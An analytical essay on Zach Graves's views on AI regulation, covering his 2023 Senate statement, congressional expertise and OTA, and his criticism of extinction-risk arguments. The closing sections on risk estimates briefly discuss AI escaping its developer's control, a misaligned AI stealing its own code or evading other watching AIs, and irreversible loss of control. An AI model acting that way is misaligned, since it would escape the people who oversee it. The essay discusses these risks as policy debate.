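# Zach Graves's views on AI regulation and frontier AI risk

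## Who Zach Graves is and where the views are recorded

Zach Graves is president and chief executive of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington, DC. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared and while Congress was working out how to respond, he submitted a written statement on AI to a Senate forum and spoke to Politico about people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Those two texts remain the main evidence of his own views on regulating AI. FAI has since become a prominent conservative voice on the subject, and its staff publish so often that it is easy to mistake their opinions for his.

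### Career

Graves's career began at libertarian and free-market policy groups. Graves worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as manager of new media, and at America's Future Foundation, a network for young professionals on the right. Graves then ran the technology and innovation policy programme at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, before moving to the Lincoln Network, which later became FAI. According to the Institute for Progress's profile *Zachary Graves*, Graves joined the Lincoln Network as head of policy and was later promoted to executive director. A biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school lists Graves as executive director of the Lincoln Network, so the promotion came before the name change. The Foundation for American Innovation's profile *Zach Graves* lists Graves's current title and a seat on FAI's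 board.

Graves also sits on the Polaris Council, which advises the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, on science and technology. Graves is also a board member and treasurer of the Institute for Progress, a think tank for science and innovation policy. Both roles fit a career-long interest in how Congress gets technical advice. Graves's most recent publications, from October 2026, include a fact sheet on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. Graves's main concern has been the competence of Congress, and AI is one subject among several.

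### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network, and took its current name when it relaunched in 2023. It is a charity, and since March 2026 it has had a separate lobbying affiliate, FAI Action. On its *About* page, FAI describes its aim as "aligning technology with human ends" and its method as bringing technologists and policymakers closer together. It is optimistic about technology but less libertarian than Graves's earlier employers might suggest, because more of its programme is about making government work better than about reducing government interference.

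*FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) reports that the organisation's revenue grew from about $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, though the 2025 figure is unaudited. It also reports more than 30 full-time staff and 27 non-resident fellows. Foundations and other nonprofits gave 56 percent of the 2025 money, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. The median donor gave $25,000 and the average donor $145,000, so a few large gifts must account for much of the total.

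FAI has received money from both sides of the dispute over AI regulation, in which each side often questions the other's funding. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors have included the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and the venture capital firm a16z, an outspoken opponent of AI regulation. Its philanthropic supporters have included Stand Together Trust and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, both well-known funders on the right, as well as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the best-known funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI. FAI does not give amounts or dates for this support, so readers can't tell from the list who pays for its AI work.

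AI is one of the Foundation for American Innovation's four largest programmes by funding. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* describes work in 2026 on frontier AI, robotics, nuclear deterrence, surveillance, and the data centres and power that AI needs. One fellow, Daniel King, has pushed for more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Another, Blaine Dillingham, studies surveillance and the concentration of power, and argued in a public debate against pausing development of the most advanced systems. A third, Vinny Pimpale, studies what would happen to nuclear deterrence if one country's AI pulled far ahead. *About Policy Gradients*, which introduces the team's newsletter, says the team writes both for people who build AI and for people who make the rules for it, and is "not neutral on what comes next."

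The team also runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time course for about 20 conservative policy professionals in Washington at a time. It had reached its third round by mid-2026. A newer network, which FAI runs with the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, brings together almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. These programmes probably give FAI more reach among Republican staff than its papers do, though FAI has published no measure of that.

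### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often use a measurable stand-in, such as the amount of computing power or money used to train the model.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the organised worry about existential risk from AI comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to the utilitarianism of Peter Singer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and early research on AI's long-term effects at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Some of its members adopted longtermism, the view that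 we should give great moral weight to how our choices affect people in the far future. According to Fortune (2025), longtermists put preventing pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI ahead of nearer causes. EA donors are a major source of funding for work on AI risk, and people in Washington now use the EA label to accuse as well as to describe.

Light-touch regulation means relying mainly on existing law and voluntary standards, with few or no new duties that apply before harm occurs. People use the phrase as both praise and criticism. A 2026 White House order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The digital-rights group EFF called this "light-touch" but objected that the government had put export controls on one class of models while leaving comparable ones to the voluntary scheme. In its second-quarter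 update, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) counted the scheme as progress, partly because the order creates no mandatory licence.

Targeted regulation means new rules that apply only to a defined problem or a small class of developers. It is compatible with light regulation elsewhere. Someone can oppose a general licensing regime for AI and still want a binding legal requirement to address one specific danger. Much of the confusion about who is "for" or "against" AI regulation comes from overlooking this.

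Preemption is when federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can do this expressly by writing the prohibition into a statute. Conservatives were divided over one such provision, the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws in the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

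### Three conservative camps

Conservatives disagree about AI in roughly three directions. Accelerationists want companies to build and release AI as fast as possible, and see most regulation as the greater danger. Their best-known voice is David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", who argued in June 2026 that the United States leads China by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Safety-minded conservatives think advanced AI poses severe risks that call for government action. They gained some organised backing in July 2026, when the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million effort to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Populists are hostile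 to the large technology companies and worry about children, jobs and the treatment of conservatives online. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, written by Cochrane (2025) for the Heritage Foundation, makes their case against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first backed the moratorium, then opposed it, warning that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups (GW Regulatory Studies Center 2025). The Daily Herald described technology regulation as dividing Donald Trump's coalition, with technology donors on one side and populists on the other. The camps are loose, and a politician's vote does not always show which one they belong to, because fear of extinction and dislike of Big Tech can both lead someone to oppose the same moratorium.

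### The public record

The items below, listed by date, are those relevant to Graves and AI. They vary greatly in how much of the wording is Graves's own.

- 29 November 2023, a prepared statement. Graves, in *Statement of Zachary Graves*, addressed a Senate forum on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, and used it to recommend narrow rules and more expertise in Congress. This is the best single piece of evidence, because Graves is the only named author and had time to choose the words. But the forum had a set topic, mostly copyright, so the absence of extinction risk from the statement means very little.

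- December 2023, interview remarks. Politico quoted Graves criticising arguments about extinction from AI. The words are Graves's, but a reporter chose which ones to print and what to put around them. No other item on this list takes up extinction-risk arguments directly.

- 6 January 2026, an institutional review. FAI's account of its growth in 2025 carries no byline, but Graves refers to it as a personal text ("As I noted in a January review") in the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) letter for the first quarter. It is a good guide to how Graves presents FAI to donors. It contains no proposal for regulating AI.

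- Early 2026, an article. Graves, Jeremy Harrell and Drew Bond wrote an op-ed for The Washington Reporter on using federal energy financing "to Win on Energy and AI". It has three authors, and its subject is power supply.

- Early 2026, a talk. Graves spoke at the Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only conference on the future of AI. The first-quarter letter mentions the appearance and gives no account of what Graves said, so it is evidence of attendance and nothing more.

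- 27 February 2026, a post on FAI's website. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk. *FAI Experts* (2026), which the first-quarter letter credits to Graves and FAI's executive vice president Max Bodach, is mostly a digest of what their colleagues Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond had already said. Graves and Bodach add a frame and a conclusion: either penalty would threaten American leadership in frontier AI, and the two sides should find a way out. The post concerns government coercion of one company, which is itself an FAI supporter. It would be a stretch to get a view on safety rules out of it.

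- 4 June 2026, an open letter. More than a hundred people, among them Graves and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called on legislators to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records of them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), FAI describes its scholars as co-organisers, while the second-quarter update names Graves, Ball and Josh Wentzel as the people who led the effort. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, covered it for Fortune as a story about the chief executives. The signature does commit Graves to a binding mandate on a private industry, and so to a clear case of targeted regulation. It commits Graves to much less about AI, because the signatories state that support for screening "does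 not depend on any particular view of AI".

Nothing by Graves on AI regulation has surfaced from 2024 or 2025, whether in a podcast, an op-ed, a press release or a post on X. Conservatives fought over the moratorium in those years, and FAI's AI work expanded most then.

### Why a fellow's paper is not Graves's view

FAI's rules are a reason not to fill that gap with its many papers on AI. Its Open Voice Policy lets staff hold their own views, endorse positions, talk to the press and openly disagree with one another, as long as they stay consistent with FAI's work, values and mission. FAI also says it generally takes no positions as an institution, so there is no official FAI view on AI that its president would have approved.

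Ball was FAI's most quoted writer on AI in early 2026, then became OpenAI's head of strategic futures while remaining a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Anyone who treats FAI fellows' essays as Graves's opinion would now be attributing an OpenAI employee's opinions to him. FAI also publishes work by outsiders, such as its 2026 paper on exporting American AI, whose authors were at the Carnegie Endowment, University College London and the research group GovAI.

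FAI's work is some evidence of what Graves considers worth doing or hearing, since he is its president and could presumably redirect the AI team if he thought its work misguided. In 2026 FAI also launched Frontier Legal Defense, a project to protect American AI from "government overreach and novel legal threats", and it is hard to imagine that happening over his objection. But he could consider an argument worth hearing without believing it. The February post on Anthropic comes closer to an endorsement, since Graves and Bodach put their colleagues' arguments together and then wrote of "our concerns", but only on the Pentagon dispute.

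## Narrow rules and a better-informed Congress

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of private AI Insight Forums, where he and three other senators took advice on AI legislation. Graves wrote his statement, which is well under a thousand words, for the forum on copyright. About a third of it concerns copyright, and most of the rest is a general argument about how Congress should treat a technology that nobody yet understands well.

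### The argument

Graves wrote that technological progress has been "an overwhelming net positive for humanity", but that new technologies sometimes bring new harms to security, livelihoods and community life. He thought innovation would do best if people worked "in good faith to anticipate and mitigate" those harms. He did not adopt this view specifically for AI. *Zach Graves Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives*, written when he was at R Street, describes his team's aim in almost the same words, as getting the most out of innovation while anticipating and mitigating its risks.

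When ChatGPT was less than a year old, Graves thought that nobody had grasped the full range of what AI could do. "Overly risk-averse" rules, even well-meant ones, could therefore block useful applications and weaken America's "strategic competitive edge". He recommended that policymakers prefer "narrow interventions in well understood areas" while building expertise and oversight capacity in federal agencies and Congress.

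Graves's argument is weak where it relies on our ignorance of what AI will be good for. If nobody knows that, nobody knows what harm AI will do either, and the same uncertainty could be a reason for caution about releasing the technology. The argument favors caution about rules because of its earlier premise that technology has usually turned out well. Someone who thinks advanced AI differs in kind from earlier inventions will not accept that premise, and the statement does not address their view.

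Graves also left "narrow" and "well understood" undefined, and gave no example of an intervention he would support. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he endorsed in 2026, is probably the best illustration, since the product, the danger and the sellers are all known.

The statement fits both "light-touch" and "targeted". It is light-touch by default, because it relies on existing law for most purposes, but it allows targeted rules as exceptions. Graves named no exceptions, so the text doesn't show how many he would have accepted. The labels are also used loosely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a state bill on frontier models, calls the bill "light-touch" even though it would require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. Under the definitions used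 here, that is targeted regulation. The other half of Graves's advice, spending more on expertise, fits neither label because it doesn't involve regulating anyone.

### Copyright as the worked example

Graves listed several open questions about AI and copyright. One was whether fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, covers training a model on protected works. Another was whether anyone can hold copyright in what a model produces. He also mentioned the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their name, face or voice) and the effects on creative industries and their workers.

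He was content to leave many of these issues to existing law, apart from "some challenging edge cases", and he pointed to the lawsuits already under way. He argued that streaming, digitised books and search engines had each threatened an industry that depended on content, and that each dispute had ended, "more or less", in a balance between rights holders and consumers. The disputes were slower and messier than that suggests. Authors sued Google over its book scanning in 2005, and an appeals court ruled for Google only in 2015. Music streaming required Congress to overhaul song licensing in the Music Modernization Act of 2018. That act is a fair example of a narrow intervention in a well-understood area, and Graves could have cited it to support his rule.

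Courts have since begun to answer the question about training data. Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of a company that had used a competitor's material to build a legal search tool. The tool was not generative AI, so the ruling did not settle the question for chatbots.

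Two judges in San Francisco ruled in cases about generative models within days of each other that June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing work.

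These rulings partly support Graves's view. The judges applied an old statute to a new technology without help from Congress, and the $1.5 billion was for piracy, which existing law already prohibited. But trial-court decisions do not bind other judges, and Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about what counts as harm to the market, so their decisions left authors and developers without a rule they could rely on.

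If Congress did write a new statute, Graves wanted it to follow the Constitution's stated purpose for copyright, "to Promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and to put that purpose above the interests of any one group of rights holders. But the same clause promotes progress by giving authors exclusive rights for a limited time, so a novelist can accept the principle and still say that unpaid training destroys the incentive to write. Chhabria's worry about flooded markets is an argument of this kind. The statement also has no similar warning about the interests of AI developers, who had as much at stake as the publishers did.

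### Building expertise in Congress

Graves was much more specific about expertise than about rules. He asked for more committee staff, who draft bills and prepare hearings. He wanted more money for the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members, and for the GAO, including its work to take over the OTA's mission. He also wanted more AI expertise in the Copyright Office and the Library of Congress, and he wanted Congress to make more use of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, with a simpler contracting process. The Academies are private bodies that carry out studies for the government. Congress often gets a study by directing a federal agency to commission it, so experts may have to wait for both a law and a contract before they start work.

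The shortage Graves described persists. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published in mid-2026, FAI's Samuel Hammond describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Company lobbyists help fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million, though not all of it on AI. Courses and fellowships such as FAI's also help, but Transformer notes a complaint that such schemes too often have links to the technology industry. Permanent, publicly paid staff would avoid that problem, which is a good reason to prefer Graves's proposals to his own organisation's training programmes.

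He keeps coming back to OTA as a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress created it to get early warning of the probable good and bad effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, sat on its board. It produced some 750 reports, which laid out options and left the choice to Congress. OTA was slow to gain trust, and Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that by 1977 the founding director had resigned and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The office recovered after the board stopped involving itself in hiring and in the choice of advisory panels. In 1984 it declined a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

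The Republicans who cut OTA's funding as part of a push for smaller government never repealed the law that created it, so OTA "still exists in statute", as Graves and Schuman (2019) pointed out in *Fact Sheet*. Daniel Schuman worked at the progressive group Demand Progress, so the cause has had support from left and right for some time.

Graves's preferred remedy has shifted. In January 2018 he and Kevin Kosar published *Bring in the Nerds*, an R Street paper on reviving OTA. Graves (2018) then told the House that closing the office had saved almost nothing, given the "trillion-dollar stakes" of technology policy. At the time, he was critical of the GAO's alternative. In the R Street Institute's *Congress to Facebook’s Zuckerberg* he called it "a very small office" whose reports relied largely on outside academics, whereas OTA had its own experts.

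The GAO set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. In *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020), Graves and Schuman compared three options: strengthening the GAO team, reviving OTA with updated procedures, or doing both and giving each its own specialities. They favoured doing both. In the 2023 statement, Graves asked for less, mentioning only the GAO's work to take on OTA's mission. He did not explain the change, but he may have thought that senators would more readily fund an existing office.

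By mid-2026 Graves was again discussing a new office like OTA, which cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. He told Transformer that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. The second condition may be harder to meet, because the heads of committees requested OTA's reports. Goldman's essay for the Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to a lack of demand, because too few members ever used the office. If that is right, a generous budget would not be enough to keep a new office open.

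Graves returned to the subject in October 2026 with a new fact sheet on OTA, followed by a paper on House rules for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) files both under governance, and neither title mentions AI, so they are better evidence of what he works on than of any position on AI rules. House rules are relevant to expertise because they help determine how much power committees have. FAI's earlier *Renovating the People’s House*, for the 2025–26 Congress, presents the adoption of rules as a majority's chance to reform how the chamber works. In the rules package for that Congress, the House told its officers to keep integrating AI into its own operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. That provision concerns office tools, not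 regulation.

Eight days after the fact sheet appeared, five representatives introduced a bill to replace OTA with a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) gives AI as a main reason for the bill. The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which might help with demand. But Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026) reports that the bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors had about two months left to pass it.

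The GAO route looks only a little more secure. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) from NSCEB, a commission that Congress set up on biotechnology and national security, proposes writing the GAO's technology team into law. A year earlier, according to the advocacy group CSRL, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a 49 percent cut to the GAO's funding. A committee vote does not enact a cut, but this one suggests that the GAO's budget has little protection. Members still want the agency's help, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations* (2026) describes two House Republicans asking it to survey all existing AI law.

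### Acting on limited evidence

Regulating only what one understands works fairly well for copyright, where the harm is familiar and mostly financial, and a court can order payment afterwards. The rule is much less helpful for severe and poorly understood dangers, such as a future model that helps someone make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. Taken literally, it would keep Congress from regulating these dangers until they were well understood. Graves may not have meant this, since he also wanted people to anticipate harms.

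The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes risks in both acting early and waiting. Early measures based on limited evidence may prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities and their risks increase suddenly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage.

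Congress can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. Repeal may be slow, though, and the rule may hold back useful products in the meantime. How far this difference should favour early action depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that.

Graves's proposals for Congress suggest a reply, though he did not put it in these terms. A legislature with its own experts can hold back now and still act later, because those experts will notice the danger early and know what a workable rule would look like. Graves told the senators that part of his work was getting Congress to do "horizon scanning", the search for coming technologies and their effects, and GAO (2025) now includes it in its support for Congress. Experts could also talk members out of bad rules. The investment therefore makes sense whether the risk turns out to be large or small, which nobody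 yet knows.

But experts need evidence to examine, and the companies hold much of it. A GAO analyst without access to a developer's test results can study only what the developer chooses to publish. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) go further than Graves in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They too want "targeted interventions", but they count modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, and they discuss disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting systems. Such duties could be as narrow as Graves likes, but they would come before the understanding that he made a condition of regulating, since their purpose is to produce it.

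The other difficulty is that the reply depends on Congress acquiring the expertise before it needs it, and OTA remained without funding in the three years after Graves's statement. Lawmakers proposed AI rules without waiting for that expertise. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count, and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft federal framework for frontier models in June, before the October bill for a new technology office that he also sponsored. Kosar, Graves's co-author in 2018, points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, and he says they are their present size because it does not seem to want to spend more on them.

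## Graves's criticism of extinction-risk arguments

In December 2023, a month after advising senators to prefer narrow rules, Graves appeared in a Politico article by Brendan Bordelon about effective altruists working on AI policy in Washington. He said it was ridiculous to risk nuclear war to stop AI. He also argued that longtermism puts great weight on theoretical people in the far future, which leads its followers to take very unlikely risks too seriously. He brought up Bay Area cults as well, but that was a comment on the culture around effective altruism and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

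Bordelon's story also included a reply from Alexander Berger on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement's main funder of AI work. Samuel Hammond, Graves's colleague at FAI and one of its best-known writers on AI, defended the effective altruists in the same story. FAI's Open Voice Policy allows Hammond to disagree publicly with Graves, its president.

### Effective altruists in Washington

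Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had described the funding behind these people two months earlier. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government and think tanks. By October 2023, each of the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, in spring 2023, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had shown about 40 congressional staffers a plan for licensing advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked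 nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

The critics in that October article mostly had a different complaint from Graves's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Graves was content to leave most copyright questions to existing law, so he is unlikely to have worried that Congress would neglect them.

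Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the organization did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but did not expect any particular worldview.

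Zwetsloot added that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, so that programmes like Horizon's would no longer be needed. Graves had asked the Senate for much the same thing. FAI has since partnered with Horizon in an AI policy network and taken money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

Critics have continued to attack the funding. David Sacks claimed in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited polling, reported by Fortune, in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what the grants did. In September 2026, Fox News reported that Coefficient Giving was planning to spend $1 billion on AI (Mizell 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective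 altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*).

Some of the money has reached the populist right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a campaign aimed at Donald Trump's supporters, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project that had early Open Philanthropy funding. One of its leaders, Kremer, said the two sides' ways of working were too different for the original arrangement to last. All this is relevant to who has influence in Washington, but it is very weak evidence about the size of the risk, which Graves's claims about probability depend on.

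### Risking nuclear war

Graves was probably thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote about AI for TIME in March 2023. Yudkowsky had refused to sign a recent letter from other researchers calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall over time and no exception for militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to give preventing extinction by AI priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

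So Graves was right that someone had proposed risking nuclear war. Some reports went further, including VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which said Yudkowsky had urged the world to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear attack. Two days after the article appeared, he explained that he had meant conventional strikes, even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

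Whether the plan is ridiculous depends on how dangerous AI is. If, for illustration, an airstrike had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, it would cause 400 million expected deaths. Removing a 5 percent risk that AI would kill everyone would prevent the same number. Yudkowsky thought that building superhuman AI by anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him the strike is clearly worth it. For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, the strike would cause five times as many expected deaths as it prevented. Even this comparison favours Yudkowsky, because it assumes that destroying one data centre would end the danger, when another country might build the next one.

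Graves could therefore reject the plan without thinking the risk negligible. Many people who fear extinction propose nothing like it, so refuting Yudkowsky on airstrikes does not refute them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, responded to his fears by joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

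### Future people and small probabilities

Longtermists often reason by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Then

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 expected lives.

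By this calculation, the project is worth as much as saving a million people for certain. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and no one could measure a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk. Anyone who accepts the calculation can also justify heavy spending on almost any remote danger if the imagined future is large enough. These problems are the best argument for Graves's objection, and a strong one.

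The trillion is also doubtful. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses objections to longtermism and ways people overestimate existential risk, including in how they treat population dynamics. The number of future people depends heavily on the assumed level of risk. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive only about nine more centuries (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on comes to 9). With ten billion births in each, that makes 90 billion future people, less than a tenth of the trillion. A longtermist can get back to a trillion by assuming that the danger will fall sharply once humanity has learned to handle AI, but someone who thinks the world is very dangerous needs a reason for that assumption.

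None of this affects the argument from people who are already alive. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion of them, then

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000 expected deaths.

That sum counts only people alive today. At a 1 percent risk, the figure is 80 million expected deaths, and at one in a thousand it is still 8 million. The risk has to fall to something like one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, before it starts to look like an ordinary public-safety problem and before its apparent urgency depends mostly on the trillion future people.

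The 800 million expected deaths measure the total danger, but a policy's benefit depends on how much it reduces that danger. A law that cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would save 8 million expected lives. A law that did nothing would save none, and one that moved development to a less careful country might increase expected deaths. So a high risk does not settle which rules Congress should pass, but it does mean that Graves cannot dismiss the whole subject by rejecting longtermism.

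Yudkowsky's own article, for example, is about everyone now on Earth, and he dwelt on a child called Nina who had just lost a tooth. Someone who gives the unborn no moral weight could still find his conclusion terrifying if they accepted his probability of extinction. Graves's objection works against him only if that probability is far too high.

### How high the probability is

Most estimates by people who build or study AI are far above one in a million. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. After Coxon's resignation, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger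 considers the risk from present models low and is worried about much more capable systems that could emerge once AI starts improving AI.

Others have given similar figures, though for different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, but gave no number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, so his warning carries more weight than one from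 a lifelong pessimist.

Nobody calculated these figures from past cases, because there are none. Hinton himself says that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who thinks doom by AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Experts disagree so widely that it would be a mistake to treat 10 percent as a finding, but one in a million would be a guess too. Hubinger's estimate would have to be 100,000 times too high for the risk to be that small.

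The evidence about existing models is better. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Anthropic's latest risk report also rates the risk from present models as low, according to a post by Hubinger quoted by Fox Business. The international report is stronger evidence because Anthropic was judging its own products.

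A sceptic can fairly cite the international report against anyone who thinks current chatbots are about to kill us. The report is much less reassuring about the next few years. If today's models are safe because they lack the ability to do such harm, later models will be less safe as that ability grows, unless safeguards also improve. Hubinger's worry about the coming decade is consistent with the report's conclusion, which is about today's systems.

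The more careful sceptics object to confidence in doom. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kraus thinks they have not shown that alignment is too hard to achieve in time, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can stop and test what they are making and can use today's systems to help with the research. Kraus also thinks they have not shown that a misaligned AI would win, since it would still need to steal its own code or get into a laboratory, and other AIs could be watching it. Kraus's third objection is that they give too little weight to what society might do before superintelligence arrives. Events in 2026 lend this objection some support. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.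 Attention on that scale makes it harder to believe that everyone will overlook the danger, though attention alone does not protect anyone.

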